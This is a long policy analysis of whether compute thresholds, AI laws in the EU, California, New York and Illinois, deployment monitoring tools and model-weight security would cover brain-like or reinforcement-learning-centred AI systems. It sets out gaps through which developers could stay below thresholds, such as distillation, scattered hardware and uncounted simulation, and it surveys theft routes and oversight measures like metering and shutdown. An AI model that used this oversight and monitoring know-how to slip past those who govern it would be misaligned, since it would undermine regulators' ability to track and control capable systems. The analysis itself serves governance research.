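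Byrnes thinks the most likely error in his estimate is that researchers will miss one of the brain's efficient tricks and make up for it with more chips. His estimate is also for a mature design, three years after the method for building it becomes widely known. The first version could need much more computing power, and it might exceed existing thresholds. He doubts this would help for long, since he expects researchers to make the algorithm efficient while it still looks unimpressive. He also thinks a start-up or a university could discover it and would work with whatever chips it had.

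The $13,000 figure is too uncertain to treat as a forecast, since reasonable assumptions give answers that differ by a factor of millions. But a brain-like system would reach the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold only if Byrnes's guess is too low by a factor of 500. Governments can't be confident that it is, so they would be unwise to make compute limits their only safeguard against this kind of design.

### Why trial and error may need more

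Without ready-made text to learn from, an RL-centred agent has to generate its own training data, which takes computing power to run the agent and often a simulator too. According to *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, AlphaZero's Go-playing predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, played 4.9 million games against itself over 40 days, and its search ran the neural network thousands of times for each move. At around 200 moves a game, that is well over a trillion runs of the network to master one board game, and the only reliable feedback from each game was who had won.

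Go also takes unusually little computing power to simulate, because the computer only has to place stones and apply a few rules. A convincing simulation of a chemistry laboratory or a business would take much more computation for each step. An agent could avoid that computation by practising in the real world, but it couldn't speed the world up. If it had to wait six weeks to learn whether a patient's health had improved, time would limit its progress more than computing power would. So an RL-centred design needs a great deal of computing power mainly if it learns in elaborate simulations or runs very many copies of itself at once.

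Ineffable Intelligence seems to expect that its approach will need a lot of computing power. In June 2026 it agreed to use Google's data centres, and Google Cloud (2026) announced that Ineffable would deploy one of its largest clusters of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips. Google Cloud said that systems that learn from experience must generate, evaluate and learn from it in real time, "requiring enormous computational scale". Google has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells computing power, so Ineffable's own choices are better evidence. Fortune (2026) found that two of Ineffable's senior recruits list compute among their responsibilities, and the company made the deal before it had any product to run for customers. Neither company has published the price or the number of chips, so outsiders can't tell which thresholds the project will cross.

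A developer like this would be much easier to find than Byrnes's tens of thousands of actors, because it rents from a large cloud provider that knows who it is and what it rents. Governments could therefore use the same approach as for today's leading companies, if they counted the right things.

### What a FLOP count can miss

Limits on computing power could miss simulation, because the physics engines, video games and business software used to train agents often run on ordinary processors instead of the specialised chips that train neural networks. A developer could spend heavily on simulation while using the graphics chips that regulators watch and export controls cover for only part of the work. It is debatable whether simulation should count as training compute. Calculating how a robot's hand slips on a cup makes the agent more capable, but the same calculation could help an engineer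 design the cup. Regulators who exclude simulation would underestimate the effort behind an RL-centred agent, while those who include it would have to define which ordinary computing counts.

Computing power could also be harder to monitor if it were spread over many sites. Pretraining works best in a single data centre, because the chips must constantly exchange updates to the weights. Gathering experience is easier to divide, because each copy of the agent can play a game or attempt a task on its own and send back only the record. Almost all of AlphaZero's chips did only this kind of work, and in principle a developer could scatter such chips over many sites, none of them large enough to attract attention. Ineffable may be free to divide its work among several cloud providers. Computer Weekly's *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* calls Google the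 company's exclusive infrastructure partner, but Google's own announcement says only "preferred". If Ineffable did use several providers, a regulator would have to add up their reports, possibly from several countries, to find the company's total computing power.

If an agent keeps learning after release, it is unclear when to stop counting the computing power used to train it. Suppose a developer releases an agent after 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training, half the European threshold of 10²⁵. If its copies then learn from their work and share what they learn, using 10²² FLOP a day, the total will pass the threshold after 500 days. By then thousands of businesses, whose use of the agent supplied the training, may depend on it. A developer could also stay below the threshold for years by releasing the agent to fewer customers. The threshold would work only if someone kept counting after release and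 the law said what should happen when an agent already in use passed it. A brain-like system would raise the same issue, although by Byrnes's figures its total might never get near the threshold.

### Counting compute after training

Hybrid designs have already weakened the link between training compute and ability. Ord distinguishes two ways of using more compute for inference, which means running a model rather than training it. A company can run the model for longer on each problem when customers use it. Or the company can use inference during training, by running the model at length on many problems and then training a successor on the results, as with AlphaGo Zero.

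For the first kind, Ord's rule of thumb is that multiplying inference compute by ten helps about as much as multiplying pretraining compute by five. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that uses 10,000 times as much inference compute could therefore perform like one trained with nearly 10²⁷. It would match models well above the thresholds of 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, even though its own training fell below both. With present methods, performance often stops improving well before inference has been scaled up that far, but Ord notes that OpenAI demonstrated its o3 model using 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model.

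If each answer takes 100 times more computation, the developer's chips can run only a hundredth as many copies on the day of release. The first human-level systems might even cost more than human workers, which would give researchers and politicians time to study them before they spread. However, developers could divide the work among many smaller data centres, which are harder to track than one large site.

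Ord worries more about the second kind of spending. The compute would count as training and could pass the thresholds, but he understands the European duties to apply only at release, and a company might improve its best model many times before releasing anything. Governments would then have to make policy without knowing what the best systems could do. He recommends requiring companies to disclose their current capabilities and their immediate plans to increase them. His warning applies at least as strongly to an RL-centred design, which relies entirely on repeated self-improvement through practice, while a hybrid uses it in only one stage of training.

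Caputo considers how the industry would change if leading developers got stuck at the pretraining frontier, which he defines as the highest level of ability they can reach by scaling up pretraining alone. They would have less reason to buy ever more chips. Chips would become cheaper and rivals would catch up, while researchers would leave large companies to try their own ideas. Regulators who had planned to watch a handful of firms would face dozens. The growing number of neolabs fits part of this prediction, but the largest companies have kept buying chips because RL and inference created new uses for them.

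Among other remedies, Caputo suggests that cloud providers could count all the compute a model uses, in development and in deployment, and report customers who spend unusually large amounts running one. This would work well for an RL-centred company that rents its chips, since much of its training looks like inference to the provider. Caputo recognises that it would intrude on customers more than current rules do, because someone would have to find out what the computing was for. It would also miss work divided among many locations, and any dangerous system that needed too little compute to stand out.

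Where there are too many companies to inspect, he proposes that regulators track the technical approaches, which will be fewer, and group similar models together. Officials could then study the leading work on brain-like learning without finding every laboratory that had copied it. He also wants governments to build their own expertise and offer companies free evaluations, along with a safety certificate they could show to customers or insurers. He thinks China may have a head start because its officials already register large numbers of algorithms.

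Caputo is much less enthusiastic about controlling ideas. Governments have kept some nuclear research secret, but he expects restrictions on algorithms to fail before long and to invite abuse. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, needed only a few months to reproduce OpenAI's o1 from limited public information. For a brain-like design, though, the algorithm might be the only scarce ingredient, so if he is right, governments lose the most obvious substitute for controlling chips. The remaining options would mostly give governments more information earlier, which gives them a chance to react but doesn't stop anyone from developing the technology.

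*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes twenty tools for regulating how AI is used rather than how it is trained, divided into monitoring, verification and enforcement. They include metering each request, confirming a customer's identity, limiting how fast someone can send requests, restricting what an agent can do with other software, and shutting a deployment down. Ansari rates fifteen as deployable now, because at least one major provider already runs the underlying technology. More ambitious tools, such as a cryptographic proof that a particular model produced a particular answer, are further away, and that proof still needs years of research.

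"Deployable" means only that the technology exists as a commercial product, usually for billing or ordinary security. Ansari finds that these products work against moderately capable users when the company running the model cooperates, but that none is adequate when that company is the adversary and has the resources of a state. A second researcher independently rated seven of the twenty, agreed with him on five and differed by one step on the other two, so the ratings are reasonable, though the check was small.

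Some of the fifteen tools would suit the new designs better than others. Metering and identity checks don't depend on how a system learned, so a cloud provider could apply them to an RL-centred agent as easily as to a chatbot. Reading a model's reasoning would be of little use if the agent didn't reason in words. Continual learning would blur the distinction between using a system and training it, on which the whole list depends, because the same request could do both.

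Nearly all of them also need a company between the system and its user. Ansari's ratings cover commercial providers, and he lists models that people run on their own hardware as a limitation of his findings. This omission is minor as long as the most capable systems need a data centre. If Byrnes is right, models run on personal hardware would be the main case, because the owner of a gaming computer could train and run a human-level system without using a provider.

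## Would existing AI laws cover these systems?

A system trained on ten chips stays below every compute threshold now in law, but the legal definitions also depend on what a model can do, how it was trained and whether it has been released. The main laws are the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Legislators wrote all four with large language models in mind, and the wording fits some other designs better than others.

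### The European definition

The AI Act places duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models". Article 3(63) defines these as models that display "significant generality", competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can be built into many other products. The definition includes models trained on a large amount of data using self-supervision, where the correct answers come from the data itself, as when a language model learns to predict the next word in a text. Reinforcement learning trains a system through rewards instead, although a brain-like system might use self-supervision to build its model of the world.

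The self-supervision clause in the EU AI Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model begins with "including where", so it gives an example, not a condition. An agent that learned entirely by trial and error could still qualify. *Recital 97*, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, supports this reading because it bases the definition on a model's "key functional characteristics". But generality is easier to establish for language models, because under Recital 98 a model with at least a billion weights and large-scale self-supervised training should count as general. A regulator would have to show an RL-centred agent's generality in some other way, and Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) notes that "significant generality" has no definition.

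The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer a simpler test. A model should count as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission chose language because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and because the Commission thinks no other kind of output brings such a wide range of abilities. This is a fair description of the models of 2025, but it is much less obviously true of agents that reason in an internal form of their own, as Silver and Sutton expect.

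The test is only indicative. A model that passes it is not general-purpose if it can do only a few things, and one that fails can "exceptionally" still qualify if it is general and competent at many tasks. The guidelines don't bind providers. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, though the Commission will base its enforcement on its own interpretation.

The European Commission lists a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP to play chess or video games as an example outside the law's rules for general-purpose models, because it can't generate language, images or video and can do only a narrow set of things. AlphaZero and AlphaStar would therefore be outside those rules however much compute their developers used. Only the first reason would apply to an agent that could run a warehouse, a farm and a chemistry laboratory without any language. The Commission gives no example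 of such an agent. Its other examples without language, models of weather and of physical systems, are also narrow.

Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before their developer places them on the market. Placing a model on the market means first supplying it in the EU as part of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. A company based elsewhere, such as Ineffable in London, comes under the Act once it does so. The exclusion is narrower for a company that plans to sell its model, because the Commission wants it to estimate its compute before the main training run and to notify officials within two weeks of learning that it will pass the higher threshold. A developer that never supplies its model to anyone is not a provider and has no obligations under the Act.

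The European Commission treats a model's lifecycle as starting with the "large pre-training run", the foundational run that builds general capabilities from a large amount of data. The main run of an RL-centred agent would fit that description if experience counts as data. A brain-like system that never stops learning may have no separate foundational run, so it would be unclear when its lifecycle began. Any further development by the provider after that run, whether before or after release, counts as part of the same model, and a provider with heavier duties must keep assessing the model's risks throughout. These rules can accommodate continual learning, but they work less well if a customer's own copy learns on the customer's premises, because the Commission applies separate rules when someone other than the provider modifies a model.

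### Counting towards the European threshold

The heavier European duties apply to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". Their providers must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect them against cyberattack. A model has systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have such capabilities, but its provider can try to rebut the presumption. From August 2026 the Commission can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

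For this threshold, the European Commission asks providers to count, as a general rule, all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. That includes the compute used to generate private training data, even data the developer throws away. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. By the same logic, the compute from the 5,000 chips that played AlphaZero's games would count, along with that from the 64 chips that adjusted its weights. The Commission doesn't mention simulators, but under its general rule their compute would probably count too.

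Two exclusions could help an RL-centred developer stay below the compute threshold. Providers need not count the compute used to train separate networks that forecast or score rewards, which many RL systems use, or to train a parent model whose skill they distil into a successor. Suppose a company trains an agent with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, never releases it, and then spends 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP distilling it into a new agent. The new agent might be nearly as capable as its parent, but its official total would be half the threshold. Hybrid developers can do this too, but an RL-centred company that improves its agents by repeated amplification and distillation might do it routinely.

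The 10²³ test is narrower and counts only compute that directly contributes to changes in the weights. On a strict reading, it would include the compute from AlphaZero's 64 training chips but not from the 5,000 chips that played games. An agent that used 10²⁴ FLOP, 95 per cent of it to gather experience, would then count as 5 × 10²² FLOP and fall below the threshold, while a language model with the same total compute would exceed it.

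It is also unclear whether learning after release counts towards the Act's compute threshold. Recital 111 refers to computation used to improve a model "prior to deployment", but the European Commission wants providers to monitor compute throughout a model's life and notify it whenever the total passes 10²⁵. In the Commission's view, an agent that passed the threshold after 500 days of learning in use would become subject to the heavier duties on that day, though a provider could cite the recital to dispute this in court.

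### California and the states that followed it

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, defines a "foundation model" as one that is "trained on a broad data set", designed for "generality of output" and adaptable to a wide range of tasks (text reproduced in AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). It defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations.

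The law's definition of an AI model covers any outputs that can influence "physical or virtual environments", so a robot's movements count as well as sentences. Other designs may not meet the requirement of training on a broad data set. AlphaZero's developers trained it on records of its own games, which are a data set but hardly a broad one. An agent that practised in thousands of different simulations might produce a broad one. An agent that adjusted its weights after each experience and kept no record would never have a data set that anyone could inspect. A judge might well interpret the requirement loosely, since the law's purpose is to prevent catastrophes, but a company would have a reasonable argument that the law didn't cover its system.

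Reinforcement learning counts towards the 10²⁶ total because the statute includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. If a company pretrains a model with 7 × 10²⁵ operations and then spends 5 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning, the total of 1.2 × 10²⁶ makes it a frontier model, although neither stage alone would. In an RL-centred design, reinforcement learning is the original training run, so it also counts. It is unclear from the definition whether the operations used to run a simulator count.

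Anyone who trains a frontier model, or starts to, is a "frontier developer". According to AGORA's copy of the statute, such a developer must publish a report when it releases the model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. A developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework, and regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The duty on internal use covers systems that no customer has ever used, whereas the European rules don't cover them if the developer never sells the model.

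The revenue test is better suited to established companies than to neolabs. Ineffable has raised $1.1 billion, but investment doesn't count as revenue, so it could spend all of that on a frontier model and still face only the lighter duties until it had large sales. Capitol News Illinois' *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* quotes the opposite worry about the same figure in Illinois, that $500 million is not much money in a fast-growing industry, so the test may soon leave very few companies below it. Both worries can be right because revenue measures a company's sales and is a poor guide to what it has built.

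New York and Illinois use the same three-part definition of a foundation model and the same thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue. New York's original law identified large developers by compute, but an amendment replaced this with a revenue test, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and exempts academic research at the state's accredited colleges and universities. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed in July 2026, also sets a 72-hour limit and, from 2028, will require large developers to pay for a yearly independent audit.

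The shared wording makes compliance easier, but it also leaves all three states with the same uncertainty about what counts as a "broad data set". In *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the law firm Crowell & Moring interprets the laws as covering any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states. The firm reports that only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ operations today, and that analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. The threshold will therefore cover many more language models over time, including some well behind the most advanced.

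### Four cases

Consider four invented systems, each able to do a wide range of valuable work.

A company with $2 billion in revenue sells a hybrid model trained with 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, of which 7 × 10²⁵ went to pretraining and 5 × 10²⁵ to reinforcement learning. Under European rules, it is a general-purpose model because its training compute exceeds 10²³ FLOP, it generates text and it is plainly general. Its compute also exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, so it is presumed to pose systemic risk. In California, the internet text it learned from counts as a broad data set, its compute exceeds 10²⁶ FLOP and its developer's revenue exceeds $500 million. Every duty applies, and the company would struggle to argue otherwise.

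A start-up with no revenue releases a **simulation-trained agent that uses language**. Training took 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, including 3 × 10²⁵ for the simulators, and the agent learned to talk by interacting with simulated partners. It exceeds Europe's threshold of 10²³ FLOP even if only a hundredth of its compute went directly into changing the weights. Because it generates language and is general, it is almost certainly a general-purpose model, even though it wasn't trained with self-supervision. Leaving out the simulators would reduce its total to 9 × 10²⁵, still nine times the threshold for systemic risk.

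Coverage under California's SB 53 is much less certain. The agent is general and adaptable, but a court would have to decide whether its experience amounts to a broad data set. The court would also have to decide whether to count the simulators' computation, because without it the total falls below 10²⁶ operations. The start-up would have no duties under SB 53 if it won on either point, and only the lighter ones if it lost on both, since it has no revenue.

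Suppose the start-up had built **the same agent without language**, to control robots and laboratory equipment. Under the European test, the agent would probably not count as general-purpose, because it produces only movements and control signals. But the Commission could invoke its exception for unusually general models, and Article 3(63) would support this, since its definition does not include language. If the agent is general-purpose, the presumption of systemic risk applies straight away. Otherwise, the 10²⁵ threshold does not apply, because it covers only general-purpose models, and the start-up would have to consider only the Act's separate rules for particular uses of AI. In California, the outcome depends on the same two arguments as before, because the lack of language makes no difference.

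Few agents would entirely lack language in the legal sense. The European Commission counts computer code as text, so an agent that writes programs or types commands might pass the test even if it could not hold a conversation. The gap mainly affects agents that act through machinery or a private format.

If a small laboratory trained a brain-like system with 2 × 10²² FLOP (Byrnes's guess) and kept it inside the building, neither the European nor the Californian law would require it to tell anyone that the system exists. The system would be below Europe's threshold of 10²³ FLOP, and even if its generality brought it within the exception, the laboratory would not have placed it on the market. Its training would also have used only a five-thousandth of the compute at which California's law counts a system as a frontier model.

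Releasing the system would change the result under European law but not under Californian law. In Europe, it could then count as general-purpose by exception. If it matched the most advanced models, it would legally count as having systemic risk, whatever compute it used, and the heavier duties would apply to its provider immediately. But the duty to notify currently depends on passing a compute threshold or modifying a model that already has systemic risk, so the provider might not have to report the system. The Commission would have to find it independently or hear about it from its panel of scientific advisers. California encourages frontier developers to report dangerous incidents involving their smaller models, but this laboratory is not a frontier developer.

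| System | General-purpose model in the EU? | Systemic risk in the EU? | Frontier model in California? | Heavier duties in California? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid model, 1.2 × 10²⁶, on sale | Yes | Presumed | Yes | Yes |
| Simulation-trained agent with language, 1.2 × 10²⁶, on sale | Almost certainly | Presumed | Uncertain: data set and simulator compute | No, until revenue passes $500 million |
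| Same agent without language, on sale | Uncertain: the guidelines suggest no, the Act's text may suggest yes | Presumed if general-purpose, otherwise no | Uncertain: data set and simulator compute | No, until revenue passes $500 million |
| Brain-like system, 2 × 10²², inside a laboratory | No, while unreleased | No, while unreleased | No | No |

The answers for New York and Illinois would be the same as for California, since their laws use the same definitions. No court has yet ruled on a system like any of the last three, so "uncertain" in the table means that a competent lawyer could argue either side.

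### What officials can change without a new law

European officials have the most freedom. The European Commission can revise or withdraw its guidelines when technology changes, and it has said that it may later use benchmark tests of ability. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) shows that the Commission has already raised the compute figure once, from 10²² FLOP in the working draft to 10²³ in the final version. The brain-like system above would have passed the draft figure but falls short of the final one. The Commission explained that several of its earlier examples below 10²³ were unrepresentative of the models the law should cover, because they were research models from academic and other non-commercial developers.

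The Commission needs a delegated act, a legal instrument that lets it alter specified details of a law, to change the 10²⁵ threshold. It could lower the threshold, or add benchmarks and indicators, to keep up with better algorithms and more efficient hardware. This is the obvious remedy if someone finds a method that needs a hundredth of the compute. A benchmark could also give providers of small but very capable models a reason to notify. The Commission can't use a delegated act to change the definition in Article 3(63), but the definition's broad wording makes that less of a problem. The Commission could revise its guidelines to say that a general agent without language meets the definition.

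The Commission can also designate a single model as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel. This is the best tool in current law for an unexpected design, because officials can deal with one dangerous system without lowering the threshold for every model. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months. However, the Commission can only designate general-purpose models, and someone has to know about the model first.

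California's officials can recommend changes to the law's definitions, but only the legislature can make them. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must advise the legislature on whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The list omits "foundation model", the definition whose wording about a broad data set makes it uncertain whether the law covers RL-centred designs, though the department could raise it anyway. An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers it covered. Legislators replaced that power with the yearly recommendations, according to the California State Assembly's *SB53 APCP Analysis September 2025* (2025).

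New York's new AI office can make rules to implement the law and can add reporting requirements. It might clarify in those rules that recorded experience is a data set, but it probably couldn't lower a threshold set by the statute. Starting in 2028, the office must publish any changes it recommends, and Illinois's emergency management agency must do the same starting in 2029.

### Why legislators kept the definitions narrow

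A narrow definition lets a company know, before it spends money, whether the law applies to it. The company can calculate its training compute in advance, but it may not discover how general or dangerous a system is until the system exists. Under the California statute, the Department of Technology should prefer definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify. A compute threshold does well on all three criteria and a test of ability does badly, so the yearly review is likely to favour compute thresholds, which brain-like designs would escape.

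Narrow definitions also spare small research groups the work of compliance. The California legislature wanted to avoid burdening "smaller companies behind the frontier", and a university team with a few graphics cards has no compliance department. If the law covered every system that might turn out to be general, thousands of harmless projects would need legal advice to learn that they were exempt. Some would give up or move somewhere with fewer rules.

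Politics also shaped the scope of SB 53, which is narrower than the predecessor that the governor vetoed. To meet further objections, its supporters raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million, removed a requirement for independent audits and excluded foundation models below the compute threshold. A law that tried to anticipate every possible design might not have passed, and SB 53 at least gives California information about today's most capable systems.

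These are good reasons to leave small developers alone while they are behind. But the California legislature found that models from smaller companies could pose "significant catastrophic risk" in future, and that new legislation might then be necessary. Waiting to legislate is reasonable if a warning comes first and legislators can act on it quickly. Byrnes expects a brain-like design to go from impressive to superhuman soon after anyone takes it seriously, which would leave little time to pass a bill.

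A power to designate individual systems would be much less burdensome than a broad definition. It would place no duties on a university team unless officials had a specific reason to think its system was dangerous, and everyone else could keep relying on the compute threshold. Companies would have slightly less legal certainty, as is already the case in Europe. California could adopt such a power without changing how it treats language models. Officials would still need a way to hear about small projects, because a laboratory below every threshold has no duty to report its work. They could perhaps do so through whistleblowers, cloud providers or rules that apply to companies instead of models.

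## What would securing model weights protect?

A laboratory that no AI law covers may still want to protect what it has built from theft. For a language model, that mainly means guarding the weights, because a thief who copies them avoids paying for training.

### Why companies guard the weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, makes the case for protecting weights. It cites estimates that training cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights needs only the model's architecture, or network layout, and chips to run it. The thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights, and RAND put the cost of running the model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. After that, nobody can restrict or monitor what the thief does with the model.

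Weights are also easier to protect than the other ingredients. A leading model's weights take up terabytes, so copying them is slow and fairly easy to notice, and staff can work with them through software that prevents copying. The architecture is simple enough to be carried out "in the mind of an engineer", and many employees need to know it. Much of the training data comes from public sources.

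RAND interviewed more than 30 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff to staging an armed break-in. Some are cheap, such as using a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a computer. RAND used this list to define five security levels, each based on the attackers it should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
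|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor login, basic access controls |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Copy-resistant software, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
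| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

RAND said in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. Its experts mostly agreed about the lower levels but disagreed sharply about the higher ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough to stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a major state.

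Companies don't publish their security levels. Thiergart estimated in *Security*, an undated talk for the research group FAR.AI, that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with the most advanced perhaps starting on SL4. This is one person's impression, but it suggests that current practice falls far short of what it would take to keep out a determined government.

Anthropic's safety commitments have changed since 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the original approach as a set of if-then commitments. If a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon, for instance, the company would introduce stricter safeguards, including some against weight theft. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described this as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate security. GovAI's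 *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company changed its position in 2026 and now argues that some commitments make sense only if its competitors match them, because it might otherwise fall behind. GovAI gives one of RAND's security levels as an example.

Anthropic has kept much of what it promised. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, its existing security measures still apply to all its models and must now protect against insiders. Anthropic recommends that the whole industry guard against insiders up to and including the chief executive, and it cites RAND's SL4. A recommendation to the industry is much weaker than a promise to stop. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July 2026, keeps a section for such recommendations and an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

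### Stealing or reproducing

Securing model weights limits the spread of a system only while stealing them is cheaper than building an equivalent system. The cost of stealing includes the risk of getting caught, and the cost of building includes computing power, data, research and time. Someone determined to have the system will choose the cheaper route. Better security raises the cost of stealing, but once stealing costs more than building, raising it further makes no difference.

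Suppose a company improves its security until stealing its model would cost $100 million instead of $10 million. If reproducing the model costs $200 million, the company has made it ten times more expensive to get. If reproducing it costs $100,000, the company has achieved nothing, because nobody would have spent $10 million to steal it.

The cost of stealing a model and the cost of reproducing it both depend on who is trying. A government that already employs hackers pays little extra for one more operation. A country without enough chips may be unable to reproduce a large model at any price. The cost of stealing also depends on the company with the weakest security, because a thief can target any developer whose model has the desired ability. Anthropic is right that one company can't stop the spread of a capability that several companies have, though its argument about competitors also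 serves its own interests.

For a hybrid design, R is high, so the weights are well worth guarding, but they lose value over time. GPT-4's training computation would now cost about $13 million, a sixth of the estimate RAND cited. Competitors can also lower R by distillation, which means training their own models on the model's answers. RAND counts this as a form of theft, and one of its remedies is to limit how many requests each account can make. Weight security therefore matters most for the newest models, whose abilities nobody else can yet match cheaply.

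The weights of an RL-centred agent would be valuable for much the same reason. Silver and colleagues published the formula that AlphaZero's training minimises, but a competitor would still need hardware like the 5,000 specialised chips that generated its training games. If an agent learned from years of practice in the world, a competitor without its weights would also need years to train its own.

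An RL-centred developer would also have to guard its training environments, reward functions and learning code. A thief who took these along with the weights could keep training the agent, teach it new tasks, or change what it is rewarded for, whereas the weights alone would provide only the agent as it was when stolen. How much each part is worth depends on the task. The rules of chess are public, but a realistic simulator of a chemistry laboratory might take years to build. A wealthy competitor with plenty of chips might steal only the simulator, because it would remove most of the cost of reproducing the agent.

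Simulators and reward functions are harder to protect than weights. Engineers rarely need to see a model's weights, which is why copy-resistant software works for weights, but they constantly need to read and edit simulators and reward functions. If simulators run on ordinary processors at many sites, more people and computers will handle them.

If a brain-like design were cheap to train, its weights would hardly be worth stealing, because anyone who knew the algorithm could train their own model. Byrnes's guess implies a training cost of $13,000. Even if Cannell is right that training takes 1,000 chips, a two-week run would cost about $800,000, roughly a hundredth of the estimate for GPT-4. But if training took 10³⁰ FLOP, as Karnofsky's ratio implies, it would cost about $670 billion at today's prices, and the weights would be more valuable than any that exist now.

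If the low estimates are right, a competitor lacks the algorithm. Neuroscientists have not found it after decades of work, so finding it independently could be enormously expensive, even though using it would cost very little. The algorithm might also be short. AlphaZero's training formula fits on one line, and if Byrnes is right that the brain's method is compact, a full description might fit in a scientific paper.

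Many of RAND's measures rely on the protected files being large. If a hardware limit let only one megabyte a second leave a secure network, one terabyte of weights would take almost 12 days to copy, which would give security staff time to notice. A brain-like system of 10 gigabytes, Byrnes's original estimate, would take under three hours. A one-megabyte program containing the learning algorithm would take one second, and an employee who understood the algorithm wouldn't need to copy anything.

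### Can an algorithm stay secret?

Researchers change jobs often. Silver, Tworek and George all left large AI companies for their current projects, and McCaleb says Miguel Lázaro-Gredilla, another DeepMind scientist, joined Astera alongside George. Even if an employer stops departing researchers from taking files, they still remember which ideas worked. A competitor that learns an approach works can stop spending money on the alternatives.

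Some of these researchers don't intend to keep secrets. McCaleb writes that progress towards AGI is better served by work spread across the field "than by locking insights away". Forbes' *This Crypto Billionaire Wants To Use The Human Brain As A Blueprint* (2026) confirms that Astera plans to publish its research openly and suggests that this may help it recruit, since it can't match OpenAI's salaries. Neither McCaleb nor Forbes says whether Astera would publish everything, including a learning algorithm that turned out to be dangerous. Forbes notes that OpenAI began with a similar policy but dropped it because it needed capital and faced competition. Astera's openness is likely to last longer, because it depends on a donor rather than investors and so has less commercial pressure to become secretive.

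Byrnes thinks brain-like AGI will be developed by researchers who experiment with toy models, small programs that do nothing useful, and post their papers and code online. He thinks governments are so unlikely to regulate this work that discussing regulation is a waste of time, even if it were a good idea. He finds it hard to imagine officials treating such papers like nuclear secrets. He says that the United States once restricted the export of an algorithm, but that the restrictions failed to stop it from spreading and the courts struck them down.

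The courts' decisions were more complicated. The case he seems to have in mind concerned encryption, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. As a doctoral student, Daniel Bernstein devised an encryption method called Snuffle. He described it in an academic paper, a computer program, and English instructions that restated the program step by step. The State Department classed Snuffle as a munition and told him he needed a licence to "export" any of the three, which could include publishing them. Bernstein sued in 1995, and the department then conceded that its rules didn't cover the paper.

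A Ninth Circuit panel ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999). The majority held that the export licensing rules were a prior restraint, meaning people needed official permission before they could speak. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they judged that an export was inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. The president had no deadline for deciding an application that reached him, and no court could review the decision.

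The ruling lasted less than five months. The Ninth Circuit withdrew it on 30 September 1999 so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. Before they could, the government announced changes to the rules, and in January 2000 it added an exception for publicly available encryption code, according to IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*. The case went back to the lower court, where the judge dismissed it in October 2003 after the government said it would no longer try to enforce parts of the rules, according to McCullagh (2003) in CNET. Bernstein's history of the case, on his website cr.yp.to, gives the legal ground as ripeness, meaning the dispute wasn't ready for a court to decide.

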